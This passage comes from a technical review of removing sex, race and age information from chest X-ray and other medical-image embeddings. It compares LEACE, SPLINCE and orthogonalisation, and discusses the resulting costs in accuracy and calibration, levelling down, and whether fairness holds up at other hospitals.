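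Chest tubes are also an unusually hard case, because the 77-percentage-point difference in prevalence is far larger than the difference between men and women or between racial groups for most diseases. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of traits in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and most of these associations were much weaker. In the most strongly associated third, where β averaged 0.23, LEACE's loss from pairs that differed in the attribute was 0.031 to 0.039 for linear classifiers, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of it. In the weakest third, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A hospital erasing sex would therefore gain little from TC-LEACE if the disease were about equally common in men and women.

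### Protecting the diagnosis explicitly

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses the lost accuracy differently, with a method called SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version). Like LEACE, SPLINCE makes the overall group averages equal, but it also preserves each embedding number's covariance with the diagnosis. Of the transformations that do both, it uses the one that changes the embeddings least.

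The same paper proves that choosing SPLINCE over LEACE often makes no difference. Both methods remove the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left. If a developer trains a new linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its predictions are identical after either method. In the example, SPLINCE stretches the distance of LEACE's first number from 0.5 by a factor of 1.56 and puts a smaller copy in the second number, so a new classifier can make the same predictions by using smaller weights.

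The methods do differ when the developer keeps the old prediction layer or trains the new one with regularisation. In tests with regularisation on biographies and toxic comments, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE when the attribute and the label were strongly associated. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods, with the AUROCs of retrained linear models differing by at most 0.009. Their proof about group averages also applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE preserves the linear signal for the diagnosis, there is always some conditional leakage when prevalence differs between groups.

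### Subtracting the attribute patient by patient

Weber and colleagues use orthogonalisation, which predicts each number in the embedding from the patient's recorded age, sex and race with a linear formula, and keeps only the remainder. The subtraction that Kim and colleagues used to test what classifiers rely on follows the same principle. In matrix form,

Ẽ = (I − QQᵀ)E,

where E has a row for each patient and a column for each number in the embedding, I is the identity matrix, and QQᵀ replaces each column with its best linear prediction from the attributes.

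Correcting the embeddings from Google's model lowered a linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507. The average AUROC for 14 X-ray labels fell only from 0.789 to 0.778, and it rose slightly on CheXpert with two other models. Weber and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the attributes from the corrected embeddings, but they tried only linear probes. Some differences in performance between groups remained.

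Weber and colleagues also report that age, sex and race had no effect on the predictions after correction, with coefficients of 0 and p-values of 1. The method guarantees this result on the patients it corrects. The original coefficients are also hard to interpret. Before correction, the predicted odds of an effusion were about 50% lower for Black patients than for White patients of the same age and sex. Weber and colleagues treat this difference as bias, but they did not account for who actually had an effusion. An accurate model would also give different average predictions if effusions were less common in one group.

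Orthogonalisation has two practical drawbacks. The hospital needs the attributes of every new patient, and it has to correct their embeddings in batches, because estimates from only a few patients are unreliable. Weber and colleagues suggest at least ten patients per attribute. When the attributes are missing, they propose correcting the weights of the prediction layer instead.

More seriously, orthogonalisation can add information about a patient's group that the embedding did not contain. Suppose the embedding for the same 100 patients consists only of a correct diagnosis, W. Orthogonalisation turns it into W − 0.6(Z − 0.5), so the ill patients, who all had the value 1, now have 0.7 or 1.3 depending on their group. LEACE has no access to a new patient's group, so it cannot add this information, but it would replace every value with 0.5 and destroy the diagnosis. TC-LEACE would leave the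 embedding unchanged, because the embedding reveals nothing about group beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

He and colleagues found the same effect in the Dunedin X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural-network probe detected chest tubes better from the orthogonalised embeddings than from the original ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

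### Erasing sex, race and age from chest X-rays

To erase sex, race and age from CheXpert embeddings in the experiment described earlier, Askari and Golnari used LEACE. They then trained new linear and nonlinear probes on each patient's average embedding. The AUROCs before and after erasure were:

| Foundation model | Attribute | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
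| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

The nonlinear probe for sex did almost as well on the erased RAD-DINO embeddings as on the originals. Even the linear probe beat chance, at 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest that the linear probe succeeded because they fitted LEACE on individual images but trained the probes on patients' averages. Patients with many X-rays count for more in an average over images, so making the groups' averages equal over images does not necessarily make them equal over patients. A hospital could avoid this mismatch by fitting LEACE on the same kind of embedding that its prediction layer will use.

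Erasure nevertheless changed the errors. On BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis gap narrowed for patients under 40, as described earlier, and for those aged 40 to 60, where it fell from 0.086 to 0.035. The neural-network prediction layers used for these results could in principle have drawn on the nonlinear traces of age that remained, but they seem to have relied largely on the linear ones. Patients aged 80 and over did not benefit. Their underdiagnosis rate was 0.027 lower than the reference group's before erasure and 0.035 higher afterwards.

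Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including those they used for testing, because they wanted to study the effect of erasure, not build a product. A hospital would have to apply the transformation to new patients, and it would probably remove less of the attribute from their embeddings.

They also tested whether erasure protects the patients in the training data. They trained 200 prediction layers, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell which patients a given layer had trained on. With neural-network layers, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after on RAD-DINO, and 0.698 before and 0.700 after on BiomedCLIP. Simpler training choices helped much more. On RAD-DINO, using a linear layer lowered the AUROC to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic performance, and training the neural network for 5 passes through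 the data instead of 30 had about the same effect. The attacker's success depends on how closely a layer fits individual patients, and a layer can fit them closely without any information about their sex or race.

### New patients and nonlinear probes

LEACE makes the group averages equal only on the patients used to fit it. In other patients, a small difference remains because the fitting sample gives only an estimate of the true averages. He and colleagues derive a rough upper estimate of how much a linear probe could gain from the difference:

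AUROC ≈ Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where d is the length of the embedding, n the number of patients used for fitting, p the share in one group, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For 768 numbers and two equal groups, this gives 0.89 with 1,000 patients, 0.63 with 15,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. An actual probe would do worse, because it would have to find the leftover difference from limited data of its own. The estimate rises when one group is small. With 15,000 patients of whom 5% belong to a group, it is 0.77, so erasure is least dependable for minorities.

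Researchers have also tried to erase nonlinear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that trains a neural-network probe and moves each embedding in the direction that makes the probe least certain. Like nullspace projection, the method repeats this with new probes, but it doesn't remove whole dimensions. Belrose and colleagues point to earlier methods that blocked one family of nonlinear probes and failed against another. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe will damage the embedding unless the person doing it knows in detail how the data arose.

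Even if an eraser blocked every probe, someone who knows the diagnosis might still be able to recover the attribute. Suppose half the patients in each group are ill, and the embedding is 1 for ill patients in one group and healthy patients in the other, and 0 for everyone else. The embedding alone reveals nothing about the group, but together with the diagnosis it reveals the group exactly. He and colleagues prove that when prevalence differs between groups, any embedding that is independent of the attribute but carries information about the diagnosis must leak some information about the attribute in this way. A hospital that shares embeddings along with diagnoses therefore needs to run the separate tests among ill and healthy patients described earlier, and should restrict access to the data if a probe succeeds.

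## What must removal cost in accuracy and calibration?

Removing an attribute can reduce accuracy because the method is crude, as when LEACE damaged a linear classifier for pneumothorax. But even a perfect method would make predictions worse, because hiding a patient's group can also hide information relevant to the diagnosis. How much worse depends mainly on the kind of invariance the developer wants and on how much prevalence differs between the groups. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) worked out what each kind of invariance implies. Parikh and colleagues, including all four of the 2023 authors, tested the argument in 2026.

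### Errors forced by equal flagging

Marginal invariance implies demographic parity. The prediction layer computes each score from the embedding alone, and the model flags patients whose scores pass a cut-off. If embeddings have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too, so the model flags the same share of each group. This holds for any prediction layer and any cut-off, provided neither uses the patient's group.

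If prevalence differs, equal flagging forces the model to make mistakes. Let π be a group's prevalence, q the share of the group that the model flags, and e its error rate, meaning the share of the group that the model gets wrong. A model without errors flags exactly π. Each missed patient lowers the flagged share and each false alarm raises it, so the flagged share can't be further from π than the error rate:

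|q − π| ≤ e.

Under demographic parity, q is the same in groups 0 and 1. The distance between the two prevalences is at most the distance from one to q plus the distance from q to the other, so

|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

In the running example, 300 of 1,000 patients in group A are ill and 100 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose a model could diagnose everyone correctly but had to flag 200 patients in each group. It would miss 100 ill patients in group A and wrongly flag 100 healthy patients in group B. The error rate would be 10% in each group, and the two rates add up to the 20-point difference in prevalence. Flagging 100 in each group would avoid the false alarms but miss 200 ill patients in group A. Flagging 300 would miss nobody but cause 200 false alarms in group B. With 200 flags per group, the model misses a third of the ill patients in group A and none in group B, an underdiagnosis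 gap it would not have without the parity requirement.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound and showed that no tighter one holds in general. At least one group must have an error rate of half the prevalence gap or more. They also point out that overall accuracy can be high even when one group's error rate is large. If group B made up 1% of patients and all 20 points of error fell on it, the overall error rate would be only 0.2%.

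Partial removal lowers the bound. If the flagged shares may differ by some amount, the two error rates must add up to at least the prevalence gap minus that amount. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) shows that the accuracy of the best possible probe limits this difference. If no probe can be right more than 55% of the time, averaged over the two groups, then no decision based on the embedding can flag one group more than 10 percentage points more often than the other. In the running example, the summed error could then be as low as 10 points instead of 20.

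### A floor, not a price

The bound gives the lowest possible error under parity, but not how much error parity adds to a model that already makes mistakes. The imperfect classifier from the first section misclassifies 13% of group A and 11% of group B. These sum to 24 points, already above the bound of 20, but parity could still increase the error. Suppose the hospital equalised the flagged shares at 24% by removing 70 flags in group A and adding 70 in group B, chosen at random because the classifier provides no finer ranking. About 54 of the patients who lost a flag in group A would be ill, and about 68 of those who gained one in group B would be healthy. The summed error would rise to 34.5 points.

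The summed errors in Zhao and Gordon's own experiment were also well above the floor. They used records from the 1994 US census to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. An ordinary network had a summed error of 27.5 points, already more than the 19.7-point difference between those shares. Training the network against an adversary with a weight of 5 cut the gap between the shares of men and women flagged as high earners from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while the summed error rose only to 29.5. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but increased the summed error to 36.0. The theorem did not require that last increase, so the training method is the better explanation.

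Zhao and Gordon also prove that two groups will have similar error rates if their embeddings are similarly distributed, noise is low, and the best decision for a given input is nearly the same in both groups. But under marginal invariance with unequal prevalence, the same embedding cannot mean the same risk in both groups. If it did, both groups would have the same average risk, and a group's average risk is its prevalence.

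Marginal invariance harms calibration for the same reason, because it requires the average score to be the same in both groups. If that average is 20% in the running example, the model understates the average risk in group A by 10 points and overstates it in group B by 10. The two signed errors differ by exactly the prevalence gap, however good the model is.

A model that predicts many diseases can also reveal a patient's group through correct diagnoses alone. Petersen and colleagues simulated patients from two groups, drawing the prevalence of each disease in each group at random between 10% and 90%. The more diseases they included, the more accurately these diagnoses identified the group. To achieve marginal invariance, the developer of a network that reports 14 conditions would have to obscure all the differences in prevalence between the groups at once.

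### Matching embeddings within each diagnosis

Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, by the same reasoning as before, applied separately to ill and healthy patients. If ill patients' embeddings have the same distribution in both groups, the model misses the same share of them in each. If healthy patients' embeddings also have the same distribution in both groups, the false-positive rates are equal. The error bound does not apply, because the model may flag more patients in the group with more disease, and a perfect classifier meets the requirement.

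Calibration by group is still impossible unless prevalence is equal or the embedding settles the diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient in group *a* with embedding z is ill are

π_a/(1 − π_a) × p(z | ill)/p(z | healthy),

where p(z | ill) is how common the embedding is among ill patients. Under class-conditional invariance, the second factor is the same in both groups. The first is 3/7 in group A and 1/9 in group B, so the same embedding means odds of disease almost four times as high in group A. If a patient in group A has a 50% risk, a patient in group B with the same embedding has a 21% risk. The model has to give both the same score, which can't be right for both.

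Removal can also do harm that doesn't appear in any of the standard fairness measures. A label such as "effusion" covers both mild and severe cases, and Petersen and colleagues warn that matching embeddings within a label can conceal differences in severity between groups. Suppose group A has 300 ill patients, half with a large effusion, and group B has 100, a fifth with a large effusion. If the embedding marks a fifth of ill patients in each group as severe, it can mark at most 60 of group A's 150 severe cases, and the rest look mild. If it marks half of each group instead, at least 30 of group B's 80 mild cases look severe. The model could still detect every effusion, but it would mislead a doctor who used its output to decide whom to treat first.

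Images can also be harder to read in one group, for example because breast tissue or fat obscures the lungs. A well-calibrated model would then give that group less extreme scores. Both kinds of invariance rule this out, since they require the scores to be spread in the same way across groups.

Invariance also doesn't guarantee that the network treats similar patients alike. If a disease looks different in men and women, the backbone can make their embeddings match only by transforming men's and women's images differently, and it may have to infer sex from the image to do so. This unequal treatment happens before the embedding, so a probe on the embedding can't detect it.

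### When prevalence changes

A developer might try to avoid the loss of accuracy from marginal invariance by training on a balanced dataset, in which both groups have the same prevalence. But the hospital's patients will probably not be balanced. A group's embeddings are a mixture of those of its ill and healthy patients, so if the proportions change in only one group, the groups' embeddings no longer match.

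The model that flags 200 patients in each group flags every ill patient in group B and a ninth of the healthy ones. If prevalence in group B rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, it flags all 200 ill patients and about 89 healthy ones in that group, but still only 200 people in group A. Class-conditional invariance still holds after this kind of change, because it doesn't depend on how many patients are ill. For example, a model that misses 20% of ill patients in each group will continue to do so.

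Parikh and colleagues confirmed both predictions by training models on data where the disease was equally common in both groups, then testing them on data where prevalence differed more and more. Under marginal invariance, the gap between the groups in the share of patients flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, that gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as it should when one group has more disease, while the equalized-odds gap stayed small (0.05 at first, 0.03 at the end). The calibration gap between the groups grew with every method, including ordinary training. Keeping the equalized-odds gap small also depends on ill and healthy patients each looking the same as they did in the training data, so a new scanner or a different mix of mild and severe cases could break class-conditional invariance too.

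### Results on tables and chest X-rays

In their main experiments, Parikh and colleagues trained models on five non-medical tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets cover income (Adult), occupation in a Dutch census, local crime, credit default in Taiwan, and reoffending (COMPAS). The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert. The sensitive attribute was sex in both X-ray tasks and in the income, occupation and credit datasets. It was the defendant's race in COMPAS and the share of Black residents in a community in the crime dataset.

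The researchers widened the differences in prevalence by discarding half of the positive cases in the group that had fewer. They then compared ordinary training with normalizing flows that aimed for either kind of invariance, using three random starting points for each setting. To measure how much information about the attribute remained, they trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks to predict it, and reported the best result.

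Each cell below lists the results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. Each group's scores need a correction on the log-odds scale to be right on average, and the calibration-intercept gap is the difference between the two groups' corrections.

| Dataset | Prevalence gap | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration-intercept gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
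| Adult | 25 points | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 2.12 / 1.80 |
| Dutch census | 42 points | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 2.00 / 2.32 / 2.05 |
| Crime | 54 points | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 2.10 / 2.87 / 2.34 |
| Taiwan credit | 13 points | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.68 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 30 points | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.78 / 1.19 / 1.09 |
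| Edema (X-ray) | 10 points | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.80 / 0.58 |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 8 points | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.96 / 0.74 |

Class-conditional invariance never reduced AUROC by much, and it usually brought groups' error rates closer together. The crime data are an exception, probably because one of the groups in the test set was very small. The advantage on the tabular data is also less certain than these averages suggest, because the paper's results for individual training runs are worse for this method, with equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult.

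Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets but by only 0.01 on the X-rays. The smaller prevalence gaps in the X-ray tasks explain part of the difference, but Taiwan credit had a gap of only 13 points and its AUROC still fell by 0.07.

Some of the loss on the tabular data came from the method. On the Dutch data, the researchers also matched only the final scores between men and women, without changing the embeddings. This achieved the same parity with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, so more than half of the loss came from transforming the whole embedding. When they kept the natural prevalences, which differ by 29 points instead of 42, the AUROC under marginal invariance was again 0.71.

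The X-ray result also understates how much diagnostic performance complete removal would sacrifice, because probes could still predict sex from the transformed embeddings. Their AUROC was 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for the attributes in the tables. The researchers tried other methods at natural prevalence in a smaller exploratory study of edema, with a single training run per setting. One method brought the probes' AUROC down to about 0.5, but diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 or 0.76. Another added noise and reached a diagnostic AUROC of 0.80 to 0.81, but probes could predict sex again once the researchers averaged repeated embeddings of the same image. Hiding sex in the score alone reduced diagnostic AUROC less, to about 0.83.

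### The calibration cost on X-rays

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it misses most of the harm that removal did to the X-ray models. Under marginal invariance, the edema model overstated women's risk and understated men's. When it predicted a 30% risk, the actual risk was roughly 20% for women and 35% for men. A hospital that treated patients whose predicted risk was above a fixed threshold would have treated women too readily and men too late.

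The size of this loss in calibration depends almost entirely on disease prevalence in each group. Under exact marginal invariance, the groups' average calibration errors should differ by the gap in prevalence, and in six of the seven datasets the measured difference was within 0.02 of that gap. Under class-conditional invariance, the gap in calibration intercepts should equal the difference between the groups' log-odds of disease. The predicted gap was 0.55 for edema, where the measured gap was 0.58, and 0.72 for cardiomegaly, where it was 0.74. A better removal method would therefore not restore calibration.

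Ordinary training on the X-rays gave well-calibrated scores for both sexes because the networks could distinguish men from women (probe AUROC 0.98). The Dutch model did not receive sex as an input and could infer it only moderately well (0.77), so it was already badly calibrated before any removal.

### Why did the X-ray models' error rates become more equal?

Marginal invariance rules out equalized odds when prevalence differs, yet on both X-ray tasks it roughly halved the equalized-odds gap. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from a failure to remove the attribute completely. Their own results allow a check, because they varied the weight on removal. For edema, they were:

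| Weight on removal | Best probe for sex (AUROC) | Gap in flagged shares | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.98 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

Error rates were most equal at the middle setting, and the cardiomegaly results follow the same pattern. To see why, suppose a model detects a share t of ill patients and wrongly flags a share f of healthy ones, and that both are the same for men and women. It then flags

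(t − f) × (π₁ − π₀)

more of the group with the higher prevalence. An AUROC of 0.84 allows roughly t = 0.76 and f = 0.24. With a prevalence gap of 0.104, equal error rates would produce a gap of about 0.054 in flagged shares.

The ordinary model's gap was 0.147, so it flagged men considerably more often than the difference in prevalence justified. Moderate removal eliminated most of the excess. Stronger removal reduced the gap in flagged shares almost to zero, which went past the point of equal error rates and made the error rates diverge again.

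Incomplete removal therefore explains why the middle setting did best, but not the whole improvement. At the strongest setting, the embeddings still contained some information about sex, but the decisions were already close to exact parity. The same formula shows that exact parity would require a difference of about 0.05 in at least one of the two error rates, which is only half the original gap. On the Dutch data, equal error rates would produce a gap in flagged shares of about 0.27. The ordinary model's gap was 0.30, so there was little excess to remove, and parity raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31.

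Error rates can become more equal even when little information about the protected attribute is removed. After adversarial training, the equalized-odds gap on the edema task was only 0.033, although sex was still easy to recover.

### Levelling down

A smaller gap between groups may not mean that anyone is better off. Suppose a model misses 10% of the 300 ill patients in group A and 30% of the 100 in group B. A developer could make the rates equal by worsening the model for group A until it missed 30% there too. Missed diagnoses in group A would rise from 30 to 90, and group B would still have 30. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a common argument against egalitarianism. The objection is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody can't be an improvement, even if it makes people more equal.

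In the example with 200 flags per group, marginal invariance harmed both groups and made their error rates less equal. Class-conditional invariance equalises error rates, but Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so by levelling down. We cannot tell whether this has happened from the size of the gap alone, so an evaluation has to report each group's error rates before and after invariance is imposed.

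*Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) defends egalitarians in a dispute about COVID-19. Savulescu and Cameron had supported locking down only the elderly, partly on the grounds that keeping everyone locked down would be levelling down. Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can make a situation better in one respect and still be worth rejecting because the losses matter more. They can also deny that a situation can be better only if it is better for somebody. Neither reply gives a hospital much reason to accept 60 additional missed diagnoses. Under the first, other values can outweigh equality, and early treatment is a strong candidate.

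The objection is weaker when treatment is scarce. If a clinic can see only 320 flagged patients, finding more of the ill patients in group B means seeing fewer patients from group A, so group A's loss helps patients in group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses, which limited resources make unavoidable, from losses that a fairness method adds needlessly. A missed effusion on an X-ray is usually the second kind, because reading one patient's scan less accurately doesn't help another patient.

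Developers can also rule out levelling down in advance by combining equality with a minimum level of benefit for each group, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* does. In the example, the model might be required to miss no more than 10% of ill patients in group A and no more than 30% in group B. The only way to equalise the rates is then to improve detection in group B. A minimum set too low would still permit some levelling down. Replacing equality with another principle does not by itself prevent levelling down either. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule requiring the same share of each group to reach an adequate level can be met by lowering the share in every group.

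But a minimum can't make a model better at detecting disease in group B. If the developer can't improve the model, the gap remains. Petersen and colleagues suggest collecting more data on the groups on which a model performs badly, balancing the training data, and checking those groups' labels for errors.

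## Does removal make errors more equal, and does that last in another hospital?

Developers usually test a fairness method on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Another hospital may have different scanners, different patients, and different rates of disease in each group. To test whether fairness lasts in other hospitals, Yang and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

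### Results at the training hospital

The Boston models came from six training methods. Besides ordinary training, there were two adversarial methods that try to remove the attribute (DANN and CDANN), two that change how much each group counts, and one that averages the network's weights over the course of training. The simpler way to change how much a group counts is resampling, which draws patients from small groups more often. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead shifts attention during training to whichever group the model currently serves worst. It minimises

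w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …,

where L is a group's average error and w its weight. After each step it multiplies every weight by exp(ηL), where η is a chosen step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.3 and 0.6, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 43% and 57%.

With ordinary training, the model's miss rate for cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and DANN both produced models that closed this gap with a similar AUROC. Resampling narrowed gaps only in some cases. Results were similar for other findings and attributes, and for retinal photographs, where the ordinary model's miss rate for eye disease differed by 43 points between younger and older patients. In skin images, the gaps were already below 2 points with ordinary training.

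Yang and colleagues summarise these results with a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both AUROC and fairness. Suppose three models have AUROCs of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82 and fairness gaps of 20, 5 and 8 points. The first two are on the front because the first has the higher AUROC and the second has the smaller gap. The third is not on the front because the second beats it on both measures. In Boston, a developer choosing among models on the front could give up a little AUROC for a much smaller gap.

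The front makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because it shows the best of 216 models for each pairing of finding and attribute, and some of those will have done well by luck. Part of the original gap also came from the mix of patients in the test set. When the researchers rebalanced the test set so that age, race and disease were evenly combined, the age gap for cardiomegaly shrank without any change to the model. Significant gaps remained for other pairings.

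The fairer models were also worse in ways that AUROC does not show. The researchers measured each group's expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting patients by predicted risk and averaging the difference between the predicted and actual shares with the condition. For the label "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as expected from theory on the conflict between equalized odds and calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Fairer models also scored lower on average precision and F1, two measures that are higher when more of the patients a model flags have the condition.

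### Results at other hospitals

Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but their fairness did not carry over reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 pairings, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5. Models on the Boston front were often no longer on the front when tested elsewhere. Luck in the original selection could explain some of that, but luck alone would pull a correlation towards zero rather than make it negative.

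To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

They applied this formula to an ordinary model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. At Stanford, the model called ill women and ill men healthy about equally often. In Boston, it did so 3.2 percentage points more often for women, because the move had raised the error rate by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The formula is simple arithmetic and can't show why the rate rose more for women. It does show that a fairness method can fully equalise errors at the hospital where a model is trained and still not prevent the larger gap that appears at the next one, because nothing in the training concerns how each group's images will change there.

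### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer often has to choose a model without data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing so. They first discarded every model whose AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models, such as the one with the smallest gap in Boston or the one whose embeddings contained the least information about the attribute. For each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute, they compared the chosen model's gap on the outside data with the smallest gap that any available model achieved there.

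On average, the two rules that chose the model with the least encoding led to smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of the fairest Boston model from each training method, the DANN models had the smallest average gap elsewhere.

One possible reason is that a small gap can result from two faults that cancel out. Suppose a model relies on age and therefore misses more disease in young patients. It also misses more disease on bedside X-rays, which at this hospital are mostly of old patients, so the two groups' error rates could be equal. At a hospital that takes bedside X-rays of young and old patients equally often, the second fault would affect both groups similarly, and the gap caused by the first would appear. A developer who looked only at the gap in Boston could not distinguish this model from one with neither fault,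 but a probe for age might.

The evidence for the low-encoding rule is weaker than the paper's p-values make it look. One is about 10⁻⁹³, too small for a rank test on 42 results to produce. The researchers evidently ran the test on 1,000 random resamples of the results, and more resamples would have made the value even smaller. The evidence on race is especially thin because only one outside collection, Stanford's, records it. Race therefore enters into just 8 of the 42 combinations, all from one hospital. The probes were also linear, so "least encoding" means least linear encoding.

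### The argument that removal is futile

A proof in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It shows that removing an attribute cannot improve a model's predictions if the model is used on patients similar to those it was trained on.

They divide the information in an image into features caused by the disease and features caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a mole, these might be the mole itself and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset biased if the second kind of feature helps to predict the label even when the first kind is known. They then ask for two things from removal. It should be effective, meaning that it takes out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded. It should also be harmless, meaning that it keeps everything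 in the image that helps to predict the label in the patients on whom the model is tested. The proof has three steps:

1. Ordinary training encodes the attribute only if doing so helps to predict the label. Removal can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.
2. After removal, the embedding can depend only on the features caused by the disease. Removal is therefore harmless only if the other features add nothing in the test patients, which means that the test data are unbiased.
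3. If both sets of patients come from the same distribution, the data cannot be biased in one and unbiased in the other.

Removal could still help if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model will be used. To find out which kinds of bias make removal useful, Jones and colleagues altered the training data in five collections of X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. Each alteration affected half of the ill patients in one group. They then trained 660 models, some with adversarial removal and some without, and tested them all on unaltered images.

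| Difference between groups | Change to the training data | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | None, or a loss |
| How the disease looks | Blurred the images | A gain for the affected group, if the images revealed the group clearly |
| How common the disease is | Discarded the patients | Little benefit |
| How accurate the labels are | Relabelled the patients as healthy | Little benefit |

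Blurring represents any difference between groups in how a disease looks in the training data. For example, if doctors at one hospital diagnose women later than men, the disease will look more advanced in women's scans. Removal can't repair wrong labels in the same way, because hiding a patient's group doesn't correct the label.

Removal did the most damage where the group was hard to recognise from the image. The rank correlation between separability and the benefit of removal was 0.60 for the unaffected group and 0.56 for the affected one. Jones and colleagues suggest that a faint signal for the attribute may be entangled with signs of disease, so that training removes both. The type of image could also explain the pattern, as in the same team's earlier study of separability. The researchers set the strength of removal by checking that the adversary did no better than guessing, but Elazar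 and Goldberg showed that the attribute can still be present when this check is passed. The experiments therefore test a popular method, and complete removal might have different effects.

### Can both be right?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the proof concerns how well a model predicts, while Yang and colleagues mainly measured the gap between groups. In Boston, the fairer models had AUROCs similar to the ordinary models' but worse calibration, which is consistent with the proof that removal cannot improve predictions. Some of the gap may also have closed through levelling down, a risk that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They found that AUROC held up for the worst-served group, which is reassuring about how well the model ranks those patients, but AUROC does not measure how many patients in each group the model misses at the chosen cut-off.

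The proof also assumes that ordinary training encodes only what helps predict the label, but real networks encode much more. In the X-ray models of Parikh and colleagues, for example, class-conditional training removed much of the information about sex with almost no loss of AUROC, so that information was largely unnecessary for ranking patients by risk, although some of it was needed for calibration. Jones and colleagues allow for this case. They write that removal might help when a network has too little data to learn which features matter, because it narrows what the network can learn, but they doubt that this happens often with large networks and datasets.

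Parikh and colleagues advise developers to reduce encoding to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair, rather than aim for zero. This advice fits both sets of results. A model may be able to rely less on an attribute while still encoding it, which could also explain how DANN did well outside Boston even though it removes so little.

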